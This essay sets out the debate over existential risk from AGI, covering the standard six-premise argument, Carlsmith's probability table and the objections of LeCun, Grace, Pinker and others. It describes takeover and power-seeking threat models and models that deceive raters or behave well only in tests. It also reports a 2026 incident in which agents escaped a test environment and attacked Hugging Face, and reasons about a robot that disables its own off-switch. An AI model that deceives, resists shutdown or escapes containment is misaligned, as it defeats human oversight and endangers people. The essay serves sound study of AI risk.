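# The argument for existential risk from AGI, and why many who want AGI soon reject it

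## What is the disagreement about, and who takes part in it?

Existential risk from artificial general intelligence is the possibility that machines at least as capable as people could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world. Computer scientists, philosophers and the heads of AI companies have argued about this for more than a decade. Some put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten or much higher. Others, including people who did much to create the technology, call the idea a fantasy and want development to continue without being slowed.

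### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for AGI, so people who forecast its arrival use their own definitions. Superintelligence is more capable than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), defines it as a system that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

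An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world in which people survive but no longer decide anything important would count. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described such a world when he defined an "AI takeover" in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 (transcribed in *Driverless*, Wells 2026). In his definition, AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would have as little effect as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover, but his definition does not require it.

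Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and a system that doesn't is misaligned. An aligned system can still do great damage if its user intends harm, so researchers who worry about misalignment usually worry about misuse too.

Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, describes p(doom) as "a nerdy way" of expressing the probability that AI dooms the species. These figures are hard to compare because speakers attach them to different events, deadlines and conditions, and the same speaker sometimes changes these from month to month. In September 2026, Christiano put a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In November he spoke of something like a coin toss, but only if the industry built AI by the fastest possible route, which he does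 not expect. He added that he had no mathematical model and that any figure expressed a subjective opinion.

Estimates of extinction risk can give similar percentages but different deadlines. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, put the risk at 10 to 20% within thirty years in December 2024, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports. The second figure is at the low end of the first range, but it covers a third of the time. Hinton also said that nobody knows how to estimate the number, and all such figures are best read as rough reports of how worried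 someone is.

### How developers train present systems

The systems behind the current argument are mostly large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT. To train one, a program feeds text to a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose connections are billions of adjustable numbers, and withholds the next word. The network assigns a probability to each word that might follow, and the program shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have made the correct word more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network can continue almost any text and has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Developers then train it further using reward, a numerical signal that strengthens some behaviours and weakens others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that Christiano helped to introduce at OpenAI, people compare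 pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check that the answer is right or the code runs.

Nobody writes the system's goals into it line by line. Developers choose the text and the reward, and training finds numbers that score well. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, compared the result to drivers who are rewarded for arriving sooner and learn to slow down only where the authorities have installed speed detectors (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). Brookings takes the opposite view, arguing that AI models are tools without purposes of their own and that any impression to the contrary is an illusion. But the same article grants that a tool can do serious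 harm when its developers specify the task badly, so the two positions are closer than they first look.

### What the standard case leaves out

The standard argument is that capable, goal-directed AI with goals unlike ours would seek power and could end or disempower humanity. Nobody would have to order the AI to do this, which separates the threat from most of the harms people associate with AI, such as biased decisions, disinformation, job losses, and criminals or governments using AI as a weapon.

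The risk of AI acting on its own is hard to separate from the risk of misuse. Hinton's list of ways AI could get rid of people includes new viruses and devastating cyberattacks, and a person with bad intentions could ask an AI for either. Some people include both risks in their p(doom).

Many who reject the standard case take the other harms seriously. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that people need not fear extinction by 2030, that AI is already causing harm, and that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse. The linguist Emily Bender dismissed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development as "dripping with AI hype" (TRT World, *ChatGPT creator among experts warning of 'extinction risk' by AI*), because she thinks dire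 warnings make the product seem more impressive.

Brookings also wanted policymakers to spend most of their effort on present harms. Its case relied on a July 2025 judgement that AGI was remote and that AI agents were nowhere near doing research at the level of an ordinary technician. That judgement has held up poorly. Infobae reports Christiano's account of a test made up of freelance jobs of about ten hours each, in which the share that AI systems completed acceptably rose from under 2% to around 40% in the year to November 2026. People can still argue for putting present harms first, but no longer on the ground that there is plenty of time.

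Not every sceptic divides the worries in this way. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now head of AMI Labs, rejects both the standard case and forecasts of mass unemployment, according to Clubic's *IA : non, le bain de sang dans l'emploi n'aura pas lieu*.

### From Turing to the extinction statement

The worry is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon surpass their makers, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, described how machines could come to surpass people. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that was better than every human at such work could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good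 called this an "intelligence explosion", and researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

For decades, few people outside science fiction and a small circle of enthusiasts gave this risk much thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started out as an optimist, became the best-known pessimist and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to work on the problem. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider public. In its most famous thought experiment, a machine with the goal of making paper clips takes over the world's resources and fights the people who try to stop it, without any malice. In the same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and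 Stuart Russell warned that the long-term effect of AI would depend on "whether it can be controlled at all". Many working researchers were unmoved. One of them, Andrew Ng, compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, according to Brookings.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and brought the dispute into politics. The pause letter that annoyed Bender came out in March 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic,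 who were running three of the leading AI companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Meta's leaders did not sign, and The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* noted that LeCun's name was missing too.

The organisers kept the sentence short on purpose. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe dangers, and the organisers wanted to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts shared that concern. After May 2023 nobody could plausibly claim that only outsiders worried about extinction. But the sentence contains no probability, mechanism or policy, so signing it committed people to very little. Someone who thought the risk was one in a thousand could honestly sign it.

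### The position in late 2026

Official interest had faded by early 2025, when the governments at the Paris AI summit turned to other subjects. It returned after July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) built on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in which OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. President Trump called the claim that AI would take over the world a "Hoax".

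Of the three men who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, Hinton and Bengio are worried about the risk and LeCun is not. Hinton attended Christiano's lectures in November, called the prospect of a takeover within eighteen months terrifying, and said he would pass the warning to a group of government leaders that week. Bengio told CBS News that it was urgent to stop the advance towards systems nobody is sure how to control. According to *Jaan Tallinn Warns of Imminent AI Extinction Risk*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics, he also backed a call by Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for an immediate halt to training the most advanced models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said he was not worried "at all".

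They largely agree about what happened in July. LeCun says the agents did what OpenAI had asked of them, inside test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed", and that better engineering would have prevented it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. They disagree about what more capable agents would do in the same position, and whether better-designed environments would contain them.

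### Who wants AGI soon

People who want AGI soon often reject the standard case for existential risk, but the two positions are separate. Marcus rejects the forecast of near-term extinction but also criticises the companies racing to build AGI. Bengio expects machines far more capable than people and wants the race to stop. Among those who favour fast development, some deny the danger, some acknowledge it and build anyway, and some would accept AI replacing humanity.

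LeCun is the most prominent of those who deny it. He doesn't fit neatly among people who want AGI soon, since he has said that human-level AI may take decades, but he wants research to proceed unhindered and regards the warnings as destructive. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later the brain-research company Numenta, reaches a similar conclusion from neuroscience. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argued that intelligence and the drive to survive come from different parts of the brain, and that engineers can copy the intelligence without the drive.

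The heads of several leading laboratories accept the danger and build anyway. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 statement and went on building, although Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026 and Altman agreed with him. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction at more than 10% within the next decade. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has described his concerns about loss of control, and says the company pursues recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Coxon says some of his former colleagues keep building because they have never taken the danger to heart, and others because they feel "locked in a race" with developers they trust even less.

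Fewer people would accept AI succeeding humanity. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would in time inherit the future. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for the handover to AI and not resist it. He can agree with the pessimists that machines will end up in charge, but he disputes that this would be a catastrophe. Andrew Barto, who developed the field with Sutton and shared the 2024 Turing Award with him, signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

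## What is the standard argument that AGI could destroy or disempower humanity?

The standard case is a chain of claims, and different authors cut the chain in different places. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. People will build AGI, and probably systems well beyond it.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals.
3. Some of their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. Power helps with almost any goal, so these systems will tend to seek it.
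5. In a contest with people over power, AI systems could win.
6. People could never reverse the defeat.

None of them requires the machines to be conscious or, as Bostrom's paper-clip machine illustrates, to hate anyone.

### Capable systems that pursue goals

The human brain is unlikely to be the best possible thinking machine. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second, and that a brain has to fit inside a skull. These comparisons make superhuman machines plausible in principle, but they don't show how to build one or when that might happen.

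The argument may not require superintelligence. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine millions of AI systems of roughly human ability controlling much of the economy and many weapons, and argue that competition between these systems and people could still end in destruction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could become a source of existential risk even before it reached human level.

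A system pursues a goal, in the sense used here, if it chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome and tries another route when one fails. Customers will pay for such a system because it saves them from working out the steps to an objective themselves. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give a second reason to expect AI systems to pursue goals in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks strengthens whatever makes it keep going around obstacles. With enough of that persistence, it behaves as if it wanted things, regardless of what is going on inside it.

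In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that useful systems have to be so single-minded. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a vast number of "if this, then that" rules. It would reliably tidy the house but never search for strange new ways to do it, and none of its rules would lead it to make itself more single-minded. She adds that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw.

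Grace published this three months before ChatGPT appeared. In one future she described, customers mostly wanted systems that turn one thing into another, such as text into images, and companies could easily avoid building agents. Companies have since worked hard to build agents, so that future now looks less likely. But nobody has established how single-minded a system must be before it becomes dangerous.

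### Goals that conflict with ours

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. Carlsmith illustrates it with a chess program whose goal is to lose. Making the program more intelligent makes it better at losing, but does not lead it to discover that it ought to win or relieve poverty instead.

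Bostrom's thesis is a response to people who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to be good. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, comes close to this view. In an interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. If Bostrom is right, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that it would care. But the thesis doesn't show that bad goals are likely. To argue that they are, proponents point to two difficulties in training.

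The first difficulty, which researchers call outer misalignment, is that the objective developers write down, or the reward they use, is not what they want. Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* (2019) is the best-known statement of this problem, compares it to the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

The second difficulty is inner misalignment, in which a system learns to pursue something other than the objective its developers chose. This could happen even if the objective were perfect, because reward strengthens behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food because it helped them survive, but their descendants like the taste itself and invented sweeteners with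 no energy in them.

Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann applied the argument to modern systems in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). A network that learns from human ratings can get more reward by deceiving the raters. It may also acquire goals of its own that carry over to situations unlike its training, and gaining power would then help it achieve them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) argues that this problem is worse because some systems will be able to detect whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well in every test and differently afterwards.

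### Russell's point in numbers

Russell doubts that a more careful wish would have saved Midas, and his reason comes from the mathematics of optimisation. When a machine optimises an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result can be terrible even though the objective contained nothing harmful.

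Suppose a machine divides 100 units of water a day between a factory and a town. Its objective is factory output, which rises with every unit the factory gets. The people in charge care about both uses, and they value a division at the factory's share multiplied by the town's. The best division is 50 and 50, with a value of 2,500. A weak machine that raises the factory's share only to 60 does little harm, since 60 times 40 is 2,400. A more capable one that raises it to 90 cuts the value to 900. A machine that maximizes its objective perfectly sends all 100 units to the factory, which reduces the value to zero.

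The mistake in the objective is the same each time, but it does more harm as the machine becomes more capable. An added rule protects only the variable it covers. If the machine must leave the town 20 units, it will leave exactly 20, and it may then save the factory money by letting the town's water get dirty.

This only happens where there is a trade-off. If the town drew its water from a separate lake, the machine would have no reason to touch that lake. Proponents reply that a very capable system would run into trade-offs almost everywhere, because most of its projects would need energy, land and raw materials that people also need.

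Grace has a better objection. She thinks the worry applies to a person writing down human values from memory, who might forget one entirely. Modern systems learn from enormous numbers of examples and make different kinds of mistakes. A child drawing a face may leave out the nose, but image generators almost never do. In the water example, suppose the machine had learned to value both uses but gave the factory slightly too much weight, raising its share to the power 0.55 and the town's to the power 0.45 before multiplying them. It would send the factory 55 units, and the value would fall by only 1%. People's values also differ, so a machine whose values differed from yours by a similar amount might be no worse than a stranger.

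This is a good reply to outer misalignment, at least for systems that learn their objectives from examples, but a much weaker one to inner misalignment. Grace accepts that training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share our values, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

### From conflicting goals to a permanent loss

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, keeping its present goals and acquiring resources. Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee, which has reason to stay switched on because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the standard case needs a strong form of this claim and that the leading defences of that form do not establish it.

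If some AI systems do seek power, they would have several ways to get it. Carlsmith lists many, including money, persuasion, blackmail, new technology and weapons. He adds that copies of one system might coordinate better than any group of people. Yudkowsky and Soares think it unnecessary to say which method a superintelligence would use, just as someone playing chess against a far stronger player can predict who will win without predicting the moves.

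The comparison works only if the contest is like chess, where both sides start with the same pieces. Grace argues that human power comes mostly from accumulated knowledge and cooperation, and only slightly from individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the world. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists who ever lived, worked on it. So we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society.

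Grace acknowledges that AI systems can read most of what people have written, and she guesses that they will be better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating. Her argument mainly casts doubt on the claim that a single, slightly superhuman system could take over the world in days, and much less on the claim that a very large population of such systems could take over.

The last premise, that the loss would be permanent, sets this danger apart from other industrial disasters. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, Carlsmith writes, but it doesn't resist the cleanup. Systems that sought power would work to prevent people from taking it back. Some people would dispute that such a loss must be a catastrophe, because the machines might build a good future, and Sutton's call to prepare for a handover is in this spirit. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI may one day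 be right, but he objects to machines forcing it on people who never chose it.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. He assigned a probability to each premise, assuming that the premises before it are true. The report is about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand how gaining power would help those plans. Such systems are close to AGI, though a system could meet this definition without being good at everything.

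| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power against our wishes are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
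| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates lower the total most. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that never sought power in any circumstances, but perhaps not so hard to build one that behaved well in the circumstances it would actually meet. He also expected companies to test their systems and to fear the consequences of a failure. The other 40% is his estimate of the chance that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into total defeat. A world could recover from that much damage, which is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas and far less than the estimated $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States. Carlsmith didn't put the chance lower because a world that had let the damage get that large would already have failed to act on earlier warnings.

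In May 2022 he added a note that raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. The revision probably reflects more than faster progress in AI. If he had become certain that people could build these systems and would have strong incentives to do so, and had kept his other figures, the product would have risen only to 9.9%. Doubling his figure for the difficulty of alignment, from 40% to 80%, would by itself have raised it to 10.3%. A sceptic who put the alignment premise at 10% and accepted his other original figures would get 1.3%.

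Carlsmith warned readers against taking the total too seriously. When he tried low and high values for each premise, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess varied between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. He also suspected that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and acknowledged that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried. The calculation is useful mainly for locating disagreements, because two people who report 1% and 40% can go down the table and find the row where they disagree.

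Yudkowsky and Soares are far outside his range. They think everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. To get a probability of 95% from six premises, one would have to assign each about 99%. Yudkowsky rejects breaking the question up this way, for reasons given below.

### Losing control without a takeover

Some versions of the argument do not involve a contest for power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their civilisation through ordinary competition, even if no AI system plotted against anyone.

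They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mainly because these institutions need people. Wages have made up about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of it. Firms sell what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. States depend on their citizens' labour and taxes, which gives rulers a reason to keep citizens reasonably content.

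AI that can do nearly all work better and more cheaply would remove companies' and governments' dependence on human workers. A company that had people supervise every decision would lose business to one that did not. Workers would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take. A state that drew most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters. Companies that had grown rich by replacing people could spend the money on changing laws and public opinion, which would make the process harder to stop.

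Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could end. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps on dividends or a state income, while AI systems make more and more of the important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, even though the economy looks rich by the usual measures.

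Pensioners and shareholders already live well without working, so people can keep an income without being useful. But courts and governments protect those incomes, and those institutions still consist of people and depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes in history needed human cooperation, which limited how long they could neglect basic human needs. No known society has lacked that limit, so their claim is hard to test.

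Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI outcompeting people at nearly everything and on people failing to agree to stop it. They can therefore accept sceptics' usual reassurances that AI has no drive to survive and that every system does exactly what its owner asks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this family of scenarios and identifies a shared assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence.

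*TASRA* (2023) classifies the harms that AI could do to society, with a separate category for harms from technology that no single institution is mainly responsible for creating. These harms are hard to prevent because there is no main culprit to regulate.

AI could also be dangerous because it obeys people. AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues arguments about AI risk, lists one in which AI gives some people so much power that they bring about a future most others would consider catastrophic. Those people might agree with their neighbours about nearly everything today. As the group notes, the same argument applies to anything that gives people more power, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous.

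### Does the conclusion follow?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) give a short version of the standard argument. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but deny that existential risk follows from them, because they think "intelligence" means something different in each.

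When people say that superintelligence would escape control, they mean general intelligence of the kind humans have, but much more of it. When Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, he means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end. Müller and Cannon test the argument using one meaning throughout. If it is general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because an agent could ask whether its goals were worth having, as people do. Someone raised to count grains of sand could think it over and stop. If it is instrumental intelligence, the loss of control becomes doubtful. Chess programs are already superhuman at reaching their goal, yet they have no information about the world beyond the board.

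The chess example has held up less well than the rest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could write software and use computer networks, so they were not confined to anything like a chessboard. A system can evidently know a lot about the world while pursuing a goal it acquired in training.

Müller and Cannon make a stronger point when they say that an intelligent agent could reflect on its goals. They note that people "do sometimes" revise theirs, but occasional revision is not enough for safety. An agent also needs some standard by which to judge its goals, and its only standard may be its other goals. A machine whose goal was to make paper clips could consider dropping that goal, foresee that this would lead to fewer paper clips, and decide against it. To be reassured, we would need a reason to think that reflection leads nearly every capable system to values we can live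 with.

Their charge also applies best to the short version. Carlsmith does not use the orthogonality thesis as a premise. He asks how hard it would be to build systems that do not seek power, a question one can answer without deciding what intelligence is.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that Bostrom showed a very intelligent machine with terrible goals is possible, and that readers went on to treat such machines as likely. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on orthogonality alone. Carlsmith makes much the same point in a footnote, saying that intelligence and goals might be strongly linked in practice even if every combination is possible in principle. The case for misalignment therefore depends on the arguments about training, which are supposed to show that terrible goals are likely as well as possible.

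### How many steps, and who has to prove them?

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that the standard argument requires too many unlikely assumptions at once. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he mocked the idea that people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. He found it just as odd that a machine brilliant at everything else would fail to understand what people meant.

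The first half of this objection makes a serious point about probability, because a long chain of assumptions is less likely to be true than any one of them. If each of six assumptions is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 26%. The second half misreads the argument. Proponents expect a superintelligence to understand what people meant and to pursue its own goals anyway.

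Yudkowsky replies that splitting a claim into stages is an easy way to make it look improbable, a mistake he calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith agrees that this is a real danger of the method and gives three reasons. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier stages have really happened, so they underestimate the probability of the later ones. They also dislike giving any stage a very high probability, so each extra stage lowers the total too much. Twelve stages at 80% each, for example, give about 7%. Finally, the conclusion may be true even if a stage is false, because catastrophe could happen in another way.

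As a check, Carlsmith redid his estimate with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again. The agreement is weak evidence, since he was deliberately keeping his numbers consistent. He also points out that using fewer steps can also mislead, because someone who simply asks "will AI disempower us?" may forget how many things have to go wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues identify four ways humanity might survive, and argue that it dies out or loses all meaningful choice only if all four fail. Scientific obstacles might prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI. People might ban it. Powerful AI might have goals that give it no reason to destroy us. Or people might reliably detect and disable any systems that would have a reason to destroy us.

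The probability of doom is then the product of four probabilities of failure. If each protection has a 50% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance of working, it is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in ten thousand. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that optimists must be unreasonably confident to dismiss the risk. But an optimist needs high confidence in only one of the four protections. Someone who is 99% sure that machines will have no motive to harm us puts the probability of doom at 1% at most, regardless of the other three, and several well-known sceptics hold roughly that view.

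These figures are not comparable with Carlsmith's. He estimated the risk up to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. Even a constant risk of one in a thousand each year would add up to about 63% over a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues also leave out cases in which AI holds political power but allows people a good deal of freedom in their own lives, and Carlsmith would count some of those.

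An argument that starts from survival also depends on how many stages it counts. An optimist who thought of a fifth protection and gave it an even chance of working would halve the estimated risk. Starting from survival does shift the burden of proof to those who expect humanity to survive. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes the approach as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for what could save it. A sceptic who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the burden. Still, it is fair to ask anyone who expects machines far more capable than people how humanity would survive, and that question is harder to dismiss.

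### How strong are the pressures?

Grace's most general criticism is that proponents don't quantify their claims. They identify a pressure, such as the commercial demand for agents or the tendency of training to produce the wrong goals, and then argue as though it must be strong enough to cause disaster. But every pressure has a finite strength, and the danger begins only at some threshold. Without estimates of both, we can't tell whether the pressure will reach the threshold, or how soon. For instance, training certainly produces some error in a system's values, but the error may be too small to matter.

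In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) respond point by point to Grace's objections to the argument for existential risk from AI. They argue that earlier work had already addressed some of the objections and that a slight change to the argument resolves the rest. They also think current alignment techniques are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

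Both could be right. Grace described her objections as gaps and thought some could probably be filled. Her criticism undermines claims of near-certainty, which require the pressures to be overwhelming at every step. It has less effect on an estimate like Carlsmith's, which already allows for each pressure to fall short. It also doesn't support confident scepticism, which would require knowing that the pressures are weak.

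### Objections that leave the premises alone

Swoboda and colleagues examined three objections that are common in newspapers and interviews but rare in academic journals. The team is not neutral, since one member, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

The first objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than warnings of extinction do. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The examples Swoboda and colleagues give are mostly American and several years old. Even if the standard argument is a distraction, it could still be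 correct, because the objection is about what people should discuss.

Other critics say the real danger is human folly, so we should work on reducing that and ignore rogue machines. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this claim is either false or empty. Several careful teams might each do something harmless that becomes dangerous in combination, which would be a danger without folly in the ordinary sense. If that counts as folly too, then so does the cause of every technological accident, and the advice to reduce folly is too vague to act on. Finding out which kinds of folly matter most would probably require studying the scenarios these critics want to ignore.

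The third objection is that people will have many chances to stop, since a superintelligence would need electricity, chips and repairs, which people could withhold. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since become more worried, mainly about misuse. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence, by definition, would greatly surpass people at planning and persuasion, and so would probably get around such obstacles. That reply relies heavily on the definition and assumes that enough intelligence will overcome any disadvantage in resources, which Grace questions.

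The two sides have more in common when it comes to stopping before anyone has built a superintelligence. Pinker's advice on a doomsday computer was "don't build one", and Swoboda and colleagues regard the pause letter as an attempt to follow the same principle. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that a ban would last, because each developer gains by continuing while everybody shares the risk. They think a serious accident might change that, as nuclear accidents slowed the construction of reactors, but they point out that cars kill more than a million people a year and no government has banned them.

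## Would a machine resist being switched off if nobody gave it a survival instinct?

In September 2019, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, disputed the standard case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that people associate intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Natural selection gave even the simplest organisms a survival instinct, they argued, but AI never went through natural selection, so it has no such instinct and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

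Zador and LeCun concluded that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Evidence from other animals supports this view. Orangutans are among the cleverest animals, but live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates.

This is good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to rule, but few proponents claim that it does. Their argument, called instrumental convergence (a term many AI researchers don't know), is that some means are useful for many different goals, so a machine could pursue them without having an instinct to. Nobody is born with an instinct to save money, yet people with very different plans do it because money helps with most of them. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that staying switched on would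 be useful to machines in the same way.

### The exchange on Facebook

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the public argument that the article set off on Facebook. Russell began with his example of a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing that button, even though the robot feels no hatred and has no survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

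When Bengio asked him to respond, LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it applied only in a fantasy world, where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines were stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He argued that the robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee. Designers would also include terms in the objective that penalised harmful behaviour, and could add more when they discovered new problems. If all that failed, people could attack the machine physically, or build a second machine just to neutralise it. He thought the specialised machine would always win if both had similar computing power. He later compared the coffee robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people but which nobody would build.

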